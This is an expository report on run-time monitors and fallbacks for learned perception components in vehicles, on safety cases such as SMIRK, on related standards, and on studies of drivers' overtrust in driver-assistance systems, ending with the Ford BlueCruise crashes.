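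If the detector were untrustworthy for 10% of the drive, the same monitor would be right for 68% of the time it spent sounding an alarm, but this would fall below 2% if the detector were untrustworthy for only 0.1% of the drive. Improving the detector therefore makes the monitor's alarms less likely to be correct. In the original example, the monitor would need a false-alarm rate below 1% to be right for half of its alarm time.

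Most warnings from Langford's oracles would be false if damaging raindrops were rare. Suppose damaging raindrops are on the lens for 1% of a wet drive and harmless ones for the rest. With the 11.7% false-alarm rate from KITTI, at most 8% of the warnings would be right, even if the oracle recognised every damaging raindrop. That false-alarm rate dates from 2022 and describes one detector design. A newer detector may do better, but it would have to cut false alarms by more than a factor of ten for half its warnings to be right.

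A monitor can reduce false alarms by waiting for a second alarm before acting. If errors at successive checks are independent, two false alarms in a row occur only 0.25% of the time, and the monitor detects 90% of the untrustworthy periods. Its alarms are then right about 78% of the time. But errors are rarely independent, because a wet road that causes a false alarm at one check is still there at the next. Waiting also delays the response when the alarm is correct. Uber's one-second delay before emergency braking in Tempe was meant to reduce false alarms, but it also delayed the response to a pedestrian.

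### What the vehicle does instead

Whether a vehicle should act on a doubtful alarm depends on how much harm the action itself could cause. In the 1% example, there are about 5.2 minutes of false alarm for every minute of correct alarm (297 to 57), so a fallback manoeuvre is worthwhile only if it prevents more than 5.2 times as much harm in a correct alarm as it causes in a false one. Slowing a little on a quiet street probably meets that condition, but stopping in the fast lane of a motorway probably doesn't.

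Aircraft can have a simpler fallback than cars. *Responsible (use of) AI* describes Auto-GCAS, a system that monitors a military aircraft's path and takes over from the pilot when it predicts a collision with the ground. It rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. Engineers could choose this manoeuvre in advance because climbing away from the ground nearly always helps. A car has no equivalent manoeuvre, because braking can cause a rear-end collision, changing lanes requires knowing who is in the next lane, and a car stopped on a motorway becomes an obstacle.

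The right fallback depends on the vehicle's surroundings. When the competency score for the whole image is low, one version of Pohland and Tomlin's planner for a lunar vehicle backs up slightly and turns. This may be sensible among craters, but a car in traffic can't do it. Another version scores each region of the image and rejects only the paths that cross unfamiliar regions. Both versions belong to a set of planners that greatly reduced collisions with unfamiliar obstacles, and Pohland and Tomlin found the regional scores particularly valuable for reaching the goal efficiently. A car could use regional scores to steer around an unfamiliar object without treating the whole road as unfamiliar.

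False alarms do less harm when the response is graded. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) describes a system with three commands for an aircraft on a runway: normal, slow and halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives both the learned component and the monitor more time to improve their estimates.

Slowing down can help a car a great deal. If the car reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it needs 21 metres to stop from 14 metres per second (about 50 km/h), 7 to react and 14 to brake. At half that speed it needs only 7 metres in all. If a pedestrian first becomes visible at 42 metres and the camera takes ten images a second, the detector has 60 images in which to find her before the car reaches her at the lower speed, compared with 30 at the higher speed. The extra images help less if the detector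 keeps missing her for the same reason.

The fallback can also depend on the component that the vehicle has just stopped trusting. If the monitor rejects the camera's detections in fog and the car then uses the same camera to find a place to pull over, it may steer towards a pedestrian on the shoulder. Separate sensors reduce this risk, but the vehicle must still decide which to use. The Collins system has monitors based on computer vision, satellite positioning and inertial sensors, and continually selects the one with the highest confidence. This works well if the confidence estimates are calibrated, but the rule will tend to select an overconfident monitor even when it is wrong.

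Knowing what caused an alarm would help the vehicle choose a response. It can wash a muddy lens and carry on, but on ice it has to slow down, and with a failed sensor it may have to stop. In their position paper, Ruchkin and colleagues leave open how to respond to low confidence, but they suggest that separate assumption monitors could help identify the cause. A vehicle that cannot resolve the problem itself can ask a person to take over or ask a remote worker a question. Either person may also be wrong, as the remote Waymo worker was about the school bus in Austin.

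## Showing assessors and regulators how far a component can be relied on

Somebody has to decide whether a vehicle may drive before it can act on a run-time monitor's alarms. An assessor can't judge a learned detector by inspecting it and rarely has time to watch it work in every condition. The developer therefore has to present the evidence in a form an outsider can follow and challenge.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

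Developers usually show how far a component can be relied on with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A claim in a safety case is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the detector misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, by day, on dry rural roads". Evidence includes test results, design documents and inspection reports. Test results alone don't show an assessor how the detector will perform on the road, so the argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, for example because the test images resemble the roads in the claim and the testers had no part in the training.

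Engineers also use the broader term assurance case, which covers properties other than safety. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) takes its definition from an international standard that requires assumptions to be explicit. Stating them matters when one company builds on another's work. A supplier's case for a detector may assume a clean lens. The car manufacturer can include that case in its own, but must then show that the lens stays clean or that the car can detect when it is dirty. If the manufacturer overlooks the assumption, both cases can look complete even though the car is unsafe when the lens is muddy.

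### A safety case that anyone can read

In *Ergo, SMIRK is safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2023) present what they believe is the first completely open safety case for a learned component in a driver-assistance system. SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a simulator. When its radar predicts a collision within four seconds, a learned detector searches the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a run-time monitor called the safety cage uses an autoencoder to test whether the object resembles the training data. SMIRK brakes only if the object passes this test.

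The cage is meant to prevent "ghost braking", which is braking for something that isn't a pedestrian. The team rated a missed pedestrian as the more severe hazard, but a driver can still brake in that case and has no chance to counteract sudden full braking.

The team followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York for building safety cases for learned components. It has six stages and produces 34 documents, datasets and other items.

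| AMLAS stage | What the SMIRK team had to show |
|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Which safety requirements the component must meet, and where |
| 2. Requirements | That measurable targets capture those requirements |
| 3. Data | That the data are sufficient for training and testing |
| 4. Training | That the trained detector meets the targets on internal test data |
| 5. Verification | That it also meets them on data that had no influence on training |
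| 6. Deployment | That the complete system brakes when it should |

The operational design domain is deliberately narrow. It covers a single-lane rural road with clear markings, in clear daytime weather, at speeds up to 70 km/h and with no other traffic. At most one pedestrian is present, either standing still or moving in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

The data requirements fall into four groups: relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy. For example, completeness requires images of every type of pedestrian in the domain, at distances from 10 to 100 metres. Accuracy requires that each annotated box contain the whole pedestrian and be at most 10% larger than necessary in any dimension.

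The simulator supplied eight human figures, and the team recorded each in 616 scenarios. Three figures went into the development data: a man in casual clothes, a man in business clothes and a woman in business casual. Two others went into the internal test data. The verification data contained a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker, none of whom appeared in the other two datasets. This split prevents the detector from passing by memorizing a figure, as the mapping components did with familiar streets. Engineers from a company not involved in developing the detector ran the verification.

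### The results, figure by figure

These are the verification results for the detector alone and with the safety cage:

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 100 images within 80 m | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

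The first row understates the detector's performance because the team divided by all images, including those without a pedestrian. With those images excluded, the detector found 99.9% of pedestrians by itself and 98.0% with the cage.

On its own, the detector failed the third requirement, partly because it mistook pyramids for pedestrians. The cage rejected every pyramid but also many people. The number of images with a missed pedestrian within 50 metres rose from 165 to 2,927.

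Borg and colleagues also report results for nine slices, or subsets, of the data: all images, near and far pedestrians, running and walking ones, men, women, children, and people partly outside the image. The verification data contain only one man, one woman and one child, so the slices for men, women and children each show how the cage performed on a single figure. Each figure appears in about 67,500 images, at all distances.

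| Figure | Missed by detector | Missed with cage |
|---|---|---|
| Woman in business clothes | 74 | 87 |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 |
| Construction worker | 54 | 2,600 |

Most of the misses of the child happened beyond 80 metres, outside the range of the requirements. The misses of the construction worker are more worrying. The detector recognised him in almost every image, but the cage sometimes rejected the detection, probably because nobody in the development data wore work clothes and the autoencoder treated his as unfamiliar. The published counts imply that the cage left him unprotected in roughly 8–9% of images within 50 metres. That would exceed the 7% limit if the limit applied to each of the three figures separately, but it applies only to all three together.

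The detector also did badly on people partly outside the image, missing 16% of them on its own and 22% with the cage. Such cases make up only 0.5% of the verification images, so they barely affect the overall score.

The fourth requirement, as originally worded, allows two or more misses in at most 1% of five-image runs, but the results use a limit of 3%. With the cage, 2.3% of runs had two or more misses, which meets the 3% limit but not the original 1%. Borg and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the component meets every requirement.

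In tests of the whole system, SMIRK braked in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and braking hardly reduced the speed. The 25 scenarios cover every pair of conditions but only about 1% of the 2,430 possible combinations. Even if they had been independent random trials, braking in all 25 would be consistent, by the rule of three, with a failure to brake in up to about 12% of cases.

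Borg and colleagues list further limits. The simulated scenes hardly vary apart from moving clouds, and every pedestrian has the same radar signature. The cage is too unreliable to use on objects closer than 10 metres. The team has not systematically analysed which parts of the safety case would hold for a real car.

### If the data left out a kind of pedestrian

An appendix to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), the preprint of the same paper, sets out the argument claim by claim. The claim that the data are sufficient rests on two others, that the team wrote the right data requirements and that the data meet them. The second holds only if the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.

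Suppose the team had recorded no images of children. The requirements call for every type of pedestrian in the domain, and the team's list includes children, so the completeness claim would fail. The claims that depend on it would lose their support, including the top claim that the component meets its safety requirements. An assessor could find this error by comparing the list with the images.

The list itself may be incomplete. The team took it from the simulator's catalogue, which offers boys, male road workers and adults in three styles of clothing, but no girls, female road workers or wheelchair users. This is acceptable in the simulator, which has no other kinds of pedestrian. If a developer used the same list for a real road, the data would still match it and the completeness claim would still appear to hold, but the earlier claim that the requirements are right would be false. The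 evidence for that earlier claim is a report from an inspection by experts on the project. Counting images can't reveal the mistake, so the assessor has to check whether the list leaves anyone out.

SMIRK's data fall between these two cases. The development data contain no children or construction workers, so SMIRK's data include every listed type only if an assessor counts all three datasets together. Borg and colleagues deliberately separated the figures, and the detector performed well on the new ones, but the autoencoder, trained on the same three figures, apparently did not.

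### Putting a probability on a claim

Some claims in a safety case can be given a probability. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2023) demonstrates this on a simulated unmanned aircraft taxiing along a runway. A network uses camera images to estimate how far the aircraft's nose wheel is from the centreline. The assurance measure is a probability distribution over the error in the network's estimate for the current image.

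Gaussian process regression can estimate the error in a network's estimate of distance from an image. It predicts an unknown value from similar known cases, and its predictions are less certain when there are few of them. The known cases are images for which the simulator supplies the true distance, so the network's error is known. For a new image, the method outputs a bell curve whose mean is the most likely error.

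Suppose the requirement is an error below 1 metre in either direction, and the curve has a mean of 0.2 metres and a standard deviation of 0.4. The probability that the network meets the requirement is

Φ((1 − 0.2) / 0.4) − Φ((−1 − 0.2) / 0.4) = Φ(2) − Φ(−3) ≈ 0.98

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. If an unfamiliar image raises the standard deviation to 1 metre, the probability falls to 0.67.

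The network was trained on images taken at noon on clear days. Asaadi and colleagues fitted their error model to 600 images taken at noon under clear or overcast skies, then tested it on other images from the same conditions. The actual error was within one standard deviation of the prediction 68% of the time and within two 91% of the time. A normal distribution would give 68% and 95%, so the model slightly underestimated how often large errors occur. The reported uncertainty was noticeably larger on foggy images and images from 6 pm, as it should be.

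An assessor could use this measure before approval, for example by requiring a probability of at least 0.99 on nearly all images from the operational design domain. The aircraft could calculate the same measure while taxiing and stop relying on the network when the measure falls. But the error model uses features that the network extracts from the image. If the network extracts similar features from a snowy runway and a clear one, the measure may stay high in the snow.

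Assessors care more about where the aircraft goes than about the network's error. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) estimates the probability that the aircraft is within 2 metres of the centreline. It divides the runway's width into nine ranges, seven of which lie within that limit. A statistical model, fitted to simulated taxi runs, calculates the probability that the aircraft is in each range from its previous position, the network's earlier estimates, the current image and an alarm for unfamiliar images. The assurance measure is the sum of the probabilities for the seven ranges. The model can also forecast this measure a short time ahead, which could give the aircraft time to respond.

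The model is designed to spread the probability evenly when the observations are unlike its data. If each range then gets an equal share, the assurance is 7/9, or 78%, even when the model has no useful information. An assessor would need to know this to judge whether a figure of 80% is reassuring. This method is harder to apply to a car's pedestrian detector, because a pedestrian it misses has no position error to estimate.

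### How a safety case can create overtrust

The developer usually writes the safety case, chooses the tests and wants approval. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that this invites confirmation bias, because people who have to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, not for ways it could fail. The standard example is a British military Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave concluded in 2009 that the Nimrod's safety case had missed serious dangers, and that the people involved had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

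People can report results selectively without being dishonest. A reader of SMIRK's overall results would learn that the component passed, but not about the construction worker. The results for him are in the paper but not in its conclusion.

Confidence that nobody can check is another danger. If an expert is "95% confident" in an argument, no experiment can show whether 80% would have been more accurate. Asaadi and colleagues similarly criticize earlier attempts to score confidence in a whole argument for relying on subjective data and being hard to validate. Commercial secrecy also makes checking harder. SMIRK's industrial partners were so worried about liability that the team largely removed the record of who had contributed what. Borg and colleagues accept that this weakens their work.

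One reply from defenders of safety cases is to write the doubts into the case. Safety engineers use the term "defeater" for a reason why a claim might be false, and an assessor can require an answer to each one or an admission that it remains open. For SMIRK, a defeater might be "the cage may reject people in unfamiliar clothes". Answering it would take a test for each type of clothing. Listing defeaters helps only with doubts that somebody thinks of and is willing to write down.

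Independent reviewers have less reason to overlook problems. SMIRK's testers were independent of its developers but belonged to the same project. The Nimrod safety case also had an independent adviser, whose work the official review criticised. Reviewers also need enough time and data to find problems, and the authority to withhold approval. Publishing the evidence lets many more people check it. Any reader of the SMIRK paper can find the two different limits for the fourth requirement, but couldn't have done so if the team had published only its conclusion.

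### Testing the claims in service

The other reply is to keep testing the claims after approval. An in-service safety indicator is a measurement tied to a particular claim. If the measurement passes its limit, the developer must reconsider the claim.

Suppose a safety case includes the claim that the detector recognises a pedestrian too late in at most one encounter in 10,000. For a fleet with 50,000 encounters a week, that means an average of at most five late recognitions a week. If the claim is true and the encounters are independent, 15 or more would occur in fewer than one week in 4,000. A week with 15 is therefore strong evidence against the claim, even if nobody has been hurt.

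*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) develops this approach for an aviation system. It uses operational measurements to revise the assessed risk level and defines what it means for the indicators to be consistent with the arguments in the safety case. Without that consistency, a company could track hard braking while its safety case depends on a claim about missed pedestrians that no indicator tests.

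Indicators based on the car's own log also miss any pedestrian the detector never recognises. The developer therefore needs other sources, such as a second sensor, human review of recordings, or outside reports like those about Waymo's cars and school buses.

### Voluntary standards and binding rules

Two of the main standards for safety cases in this field are voluntary. In December 2024, the international standards body ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, on artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It is a "publicly available specification", a provisional document that ISO must later turn into another kind of standard or withdraw. The specification covers the whole life of a dataset, from setting requirements to collection, checking and maintenance. It also calls for safety measures during operation and an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

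UL 4600, a standard from the American organisation UL, covers autonomous products as a whole, and its third edition (2023) added autonomous trucks. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by the National Academies, which advise the US government, calls it a good example of a tool for developing safety cases. Each claim in a safety case needs supporting evidence and reasoning. UL 4600 sets no pass mark for a detector, so the developer must justify its own targets and explain why its training and test data are adequate. The developer must also address what it may not know about the vehicle's surroundings, and choose safety performance indicators to check the claims in service.

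UN Regulation No. 157 has applied since 2021 to systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without constant supervision, such as the Mercedes-Benz traffic-jam feature. The regulation is binding in countries that apply it under a 1958 agreement, and manufacturers need approval before selling such a system in those countries. The United States and China do not belong to the agreement.

| | ISO/PAS 8800 | UL 4600 | UN Regulation No. 157 |
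|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Voluntary | Voluntary | Binding where a country applies it |
| Data | Requirements and checks throughout a dataset's life | Argument that training and test data are adequate | No specific rules for training data |
| Remaining uncertainty | Argument that remaining risk is acceptable | Argument that also addresses unknowns | Demonstration that the system poses no unreasonable risk |
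| Field monitoring | Safety measures during operation | Indicators tied to the safety case | Monitoring of incidents and reports of critical ones to the authority |

The binding text is therefore the least specific about learned components. A manufacturer could comply with it without showing an authority how many children appear in its training data, unless the authority asked.

A broader UN regulation would cover automated driving in general and require a safety case, an audited safety management system, and monitoring and reporting in service. The UN forum responsible for vehicle rules planned to vote on it in June 2026. New regulations under the 1958 agreement normally take effect about six months after adoption, so even if adopted on schedule, it would not have been binding by October 2026.

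Voluntary standards can still have legal consequences. The National Academies note that international standards often form the basis of national rules, and a contract can require a supplier to follow one. In the United States, manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards. NHTSA usually becomes involved near the end of development, whereas its aviation counterpart generally takes part from early on. NHTSA can also require crash reports and recalls, but only after vehicles are on the road.

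The National Academies committee wants manufacturers to demonstrate that a system is sufficiently safe before it is widely used, instead of leaving regulators to investigate after accidents. The committee "does not advocate for the public to broadly trust" safety-critical systems with learned components. In its view, building public trust means keeping people informed of both the risks and the benefits. For SMIRK, that would mean telling people both that it braked in all 25 test scenarios and that its safeguard often rejected a man in work clothes.

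## Why drivers trust driving systems too much

Drivers base their trust in a car on what they have heard about it and on their own trips, since few have read a safety case. For most drivers, both sources contain far more successes than failures.

### What people expect before the first drive

Drivers have expectations of a system before they first switch it on. SAE International's (2018) outline of an experiment on Level 2 systems lists news reports, articles and blogs as sources of these early expectations, as opposed to test drives and ownership. *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Ayoub, Avetisyan et al., 2021) adds the brand and the maker's reputation, along with the driver's age, culture and personality.

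The name of a system can also mislead. In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) gave more than 2,000 drivers the names of five Level 2 systems, without the brands or any description. For "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using the system. For every other name, the figure was 33% or lower, even for Super Cruise, the only one of the five designed for hands-free driving. Many people probably knew Autopilot from the news, so the result may reflect Tesla's reputation as much as the name.

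In a 2020 experiment, the AAA Foundation, the research arm of an American motoring organisation, used two invented names for the same driving system. One group of drivers learned what "AutonoDrive" could do, while another learned what "DriveAssist" couldn't do. The first group was more likely to overestimate the system. But the briefings differed as well as the names, so the experiment doesn't show how much the names contributed.

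Tesla sold its more advanced system as Full Self-Driving, although the driver must watch the road at all times. *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Condon, 2026) reports that Tesla changed the name to Full Self-Driving (Supervised) after regulators and car experts called it misleading. According to Dagens PS's *Teslas robottaxi under lupp*, a Swedish article from October 2026, Tesla has since renamed it Tesla Assisted Driving. American coverage that month still used the "(Supervised)" name, so the new name may apply only in some countries.

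Drivers still receive other messages about a system after it is renamed. Tesla has described the system on X as "a guardian angel for you, and others on the road", according to Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer*. Claims Journal's *Misuse of Driver-Assistance Systems Biggest Risk to Road Safety, Survey Finds* (2026) reports that two thirds of the more than 1,000 transport specialists surveyed in ten countries thought advertising overstated what driver-assistance systems can do. The brake maker Brembo paid for the survey, which measured specialists' opinions of the advertising, not what drivers believe after seeing it.

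Owning a car does not always correct these expectations. In 2022, IIHS surveyed about 600 regular users of three systems. Of these, 53% of Super Cruise users and 42% of Autopilot users said they were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, compared with 12% of users of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. The name "Super Cruise" does little to suggest a driverless car, so names can't fully explain the difference. Other possible reasons are that Super Cruise lets people take their hands off the wheel and that its buyers may differ from Nissan's.

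### Why a clean record misleads a driver

Suppose a driving system makes a dangerous mistake once in every 5,000 miles on average, and the mistakes occur independently. The chance of completing 1,000 miles without one is

(1 − 1/5,000)^1,000 ≈ e^(−0.2) ≈ 0.82

So about 82% of drivers will see no failure in their first 1,000 miles. The table compares this system with one that is ten times as reliable.

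| Miles driven | No failure, 1 per 5,000 miles | No failure, 1 per 50,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 82% | 98% |
| 5,000 | 37% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 14% | 82% |
| 15,000 | 5% | 74% |

A driver is only 1.2 times as likely to go 1,000 miles without a failure with the better system as with the worse one, so doing so gives her almost no evidence about which one she has. She would need about 15,000 failure-free miles, more than many people drive in a year, to rule out the worse system. For the same reason, a developer's failure-free test record is weak evidence, but the driver has far fewer miles than the developer.

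The developer may also see the same system very differently from its owners. If 100,000 owners each drive 1,000 miles, their cars make about 20,000 dangerous mistakes in total. The developer may receive reports of thousands of these, while about 82,000 owners have never seen one and can truthfully tell their friends that.

The problem remains even if failures are more common. Carscoops reports that Guy Mangiamele of AMCI Testing, which evaluates new cars, expects Tesla's system to make a mistake eventually, perhaps after 500 or 1,000 miles. This is his impression, not a measured rate. But if the system failed once every 1,000 miles on average, about 37% of drivers would get through their first 1,000 miles without a failure.

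A driver's past trips may also have been in different conditions from her next one. Suppose the system fails once in 9,000 miles by day and once in 1,000 miles at night, and 90% of the miles driven with it are by day. The average is again one failure in 5,000 miles. A driver who has used it for 1,000 miles, all by day, has an 89% chance of having had no failure. On her first 100 miles at night, the chance of a failure is 9.5%, compared with 1.1% for another 100 miles by day. Her record gives her no reason to expect this change, and she may well assume that a car that has braked smoothly for hundreds of moving cars will also brake for a stationary one in the dark.

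Drivers also miss some of the failures that do occur. If the car drifts over a lane line for a second while the driver is reading a message, she will remember the trip as a success. As she comes to rely on the car more, she watches it less and misses more of its failures.

### Watching the hazard without braking

Drivers may need to do more than keep their eyes on the road. Victor and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, using three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. The drivers supervised a car with highly reliable but imperfect automation. After 30 minutes, the car ahead moved out of the lane and revealed either a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the driver had to act.

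Reminders to supervise kept the drivers' eyes on the path and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) still crashed into the object while looking at it. Explicit instructions about the system's limits and the driver's responsibility didn't prevent these crashes either. Victor and colleagues conclude that these drivers saw the object but didn't understand that they had to act.

With 76 drivers, the true share could be anywhere from about 20% to 40%. The 28% also combines the car and the bag, and some drivers might reasonably decide not to brake hard for a bag. Even so, distraction can't easily explain the result, since these drivers were looking straight at the obstacle.

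The driving-simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* compared how drivers responded to the same hazards, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road, when driving manually and when using a hands-off Level 2 system. Drivers usually looked at the hazard about equally early in both conditions. With the system on, however, they began to brake or steer significantly later and had less time left before a collision. Most drivers acted before they had to when driving manually, but more of them waited when the system was on.

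Waiting to see whether the car will brake greatly increases the distance a driver needs to stop. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 123 metres to stop from 72 mph. If she first waits two seconds for the car to respond, she needs another 65 metres.

### Does trust follow performance?

Other experiments are more hopeful and suggest that drivers adjust their trust as the system gets better or worse. Ayoub and colleagues showed 42 students videos of a simulated Level 3 car dealing with hazards such as a broken-down truck. Half of the students saw only successes in the first ten videos, and the other half saw only failures. Everyone then watched 20 more, in which the car was right about 95%, 80% or 70% of the time. Each student completed all three versions, two days apart.

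After each of the 20 videos, the students answered six questions about the situation on a scale from 1 to 7, including how much they trusted the automation. Their average ratings were highest at 95% accuracy and lowest at 70%. The first ten videos had little lasting effect on these ratings. The average among students who had watched ten failures started below 2 but rose above 3 after one more video. Ayoub and colleagues conclude that the students quickly calibrated their trust to the car's performance.

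That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports, because the students gave each rating after seeing whether the car had succeeded. Ratings fell sharply after a failure and rose again after the next success. Suppose every student gave 5 after a success and 2 after a failure, and learned nothing about the car in general. The averages would still be 4.85, 4.4 and 4.1 for the three accuracy levels. The ratings could therefore rise with accuracy even if nobody could predict what the car would do next.

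Each video also paused before the outcome so that the students could say whether they wanted to take over. These choices should be a better guide to what the students expected. The choices didn't differ reliably between the accuracy levels, but they did depend on the first ten videos. Students who had watched ten successes made choices that matched the car's behaviour more often, and those who had watched ten failures changed their minds more often. Because the students were answering questions over a video call, neither measure shows what they would do in a moving car.

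Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes*, tested people in a driving simulator. During each of four short drives, the automated car began to follow the car ahead too closely, and an on-screen warning appeared in only two of the drives. Among the 50 participants whose questionnaires the team analysed, 74% agreed before the drives that they would feel safe in an automated vehicle, but only 28% agreed afterwards.

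Warnings greatly increased drivers' trust in the system. On a scale from 1 to 7, trust averaged 4.66 after drives with a warning and 3.90 after drives without one, even though the car had made the same mistake in both. The higher trust is reasonable if drivers count the warning as part of the system, because a car that warns of its failures is safer to ride in. But if they learn to expect a warning every time, a failure without one will be more dangerous. Correa-Jullian and colleagues have not yet combined these ratings with the drivers' reaction times and crashes, so the results don't show whether less trust led to earlier braking.

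A drop in trust may not last. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) had 40 people supervise a simulated Level 3 car on a motorway, with videos to watch on a tablet. The drivers rated their trust eight times per drive. In the third drive, the car twice swerved strongly towards the next lane for about 20 seconds. Trust immediately fell by about a third, but it was rising again ten seconds after the second swerve ended and had fully recovered by the end of the drive.

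Correa-Jullian and colleagues' participants answered their final questionnaire after four drives that had each contained a failure, whereas Ebinger and colleagues' participants had a stretch of smooth driving after the swerves. This probably explains much of the difference. Ebinger and colleagues consider the slow return of trust a problem because drivers lose the benefits of automation in the meantime. But trust may instead have returned too quickly. The drivers couldn't know whether the cause of the swerves had gone, and a car that has swerved twice within a few kilometres would have to drive well for much longer to show that it won't swerve again.

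Drivers also responded sensibly to danger they could see. In an earlier drive, Ebinger and colleagues exposed drivers to heavy rain, slight swerves and the threat of losing part of their payment. Average trust was 3.8 out of 7, compared with 5.7 in a sunny drive, and drivers took control 3.3 times per drive instead of 1.3. They spent 27% of the time watching videos instead of 42%. Everyone did the sunny drive first, but practice usually increases trust, so the order is unlikely to explain the drop.

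Drivers can see rain and expect a driving system to struggle, but they usually have no cue that its detector will fail to recognise a stopped car. DeGuzman (2019), in *Driver Gaze Behaviour*, compared failures that drivers could predict with failures they couldn't, after training 16 people to recognise the predictable ones. Before predictable failures, the drivers changed how they watched the road, and they put their hands on the wheel and took over sooner. The sample is small, but the results fit the idea that people adjust well to limits they can anticipate, which helps little when a failure has no cue.

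### A month with the same car

Complacency may take weeks to develop, but simulator drives last minutes, so IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent cars to 20 volunteers for a month and filmed them. Ten had a Volvo with Pilot Assist, which steers and controls speed. By the end of the month, these drivers were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. Ten drivers are too few to establish how common this is, but the researchers compared each driver with their own earlier behaviour, so differences between people can't explain the change.

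In a later IIHS study, 14 people drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month and covered more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot. The car gave 3,858 warnings to pay attention. As the weeks passed, drivers received more first warnings but fewer of the stronger ones that followed if they didn't respond. They learned to react just in time to stop the warnings, then often went back to what they had been doing. Someone who looked only at the falling number of strong warnings might think the drivers had become more attentive.

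### What drivers report and what they do

These experiments measured trust and reliance in several ways, and the measures often disagree even within a single study.

| Study | One measure | Another measure |
|---|---|---|
| Ayoub and colleagues | Trust ratings differed with the car's accuracy | Choices about taking over did not |
| Ebinger and colleagues, after a failure | Trust ratings recovered more slowly than they had fallen | Attention to the road rose and fell equally fast |
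| *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* | Eyes usually reached the hazard about as early as in manual driving | Braking or steering came later |
| Victor and colleagues | Eyes stayed on the path and hands on the wheel | 28% of drivers hit the object |

Ratings, gaze and takeovers sometimes agree as measures of trust. All three changed in the expected direction when Ebinger and colleagues made a drive riskier. In *Effects of automation trust in drivers’ visual distraction during automation*, drivers with high trust spent more time watching videos, and drivers with low trust scanned the road more often. Of the earlier driving studies that Ebinger and colleagues reviewed, some found a link between trust and watching the road, and others found none.

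The disagreements are easier to understand if we consider what a driver must do to stop in time. She has to look ahead, recognise the obstacle, realise that the car won't respond, and brake. Gaze measures only the first of these steps. A driver who never looks up is certainly relying too much on the car, but one who always looks ahead may be too. A questionnaire might reveal that she expects the car to brake, but only if it asks about that situation instead of something as general as "How much do you trust the system?"

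How a driver responds to a real surprise is therefore the most useful measure for safety. It is also the hardest to collect, because after encountering one stationary car, every participant watches for another. Each driver provides only one result, whereas eye-tracking glasses record thousands of glances. Researchers will probably keep relying on gaze and questionnaires for this reason, but neither can show that a driver is ready to take over.

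### The Ford BlueCruise crashes

BlueCruise is Ford's hands-free Level 2 system for motorways. It steers and controls speed, while a camera checks whether the driver is looking at the road. In two crashes in early 2024, Mustang Mach-Es with BlueCruise switched on hit stationary cars at night, killing three people in total. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes both crashes.

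| | San Antonio, 24 February | Philadelphia, 3 March |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 9:48 pm | 3:16 am |
| Speed and limit | 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone | 72.4 mph in a 45 mph work zone |
| What the driver was doing | Looking at the car's built-in screen | Probably using a phone, after drinking |
| Recorded braking or steering | None, by driver or car | None, by driver or car |
| Deaths | 1 | 2 |

In both cases, the car ahead of the Ford swerved around the stationary vehicle moments before the crash. Victor and colleagues had staged almost exactly this situation on a test track six years earlier.

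The NTSB found that overreliance on the automation contributed to both crashes, but on different evidence. In San Antonio, it cited the driver's repeated glances away from the road and failure to supervise the system. In Philadelphia, overreliance was one of several likely causes, along with alcohol, phone use and speeding. Investigators inferred the drivers' trust from their behaviour, so the evidence that the drivers relied on the automation is stronger than the evidence that they held a mistaken belief about the car.

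Ford's driver monitoring made the behaviour easier. A brief glance at the road reset the timer for the distraction alert, so a driver could spend most of her time looking at the screen. The camera also couldn't distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it. The San Antonio driver received two alerts in the 30 seconds before the crash, according to *Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes*, but didn't brake.

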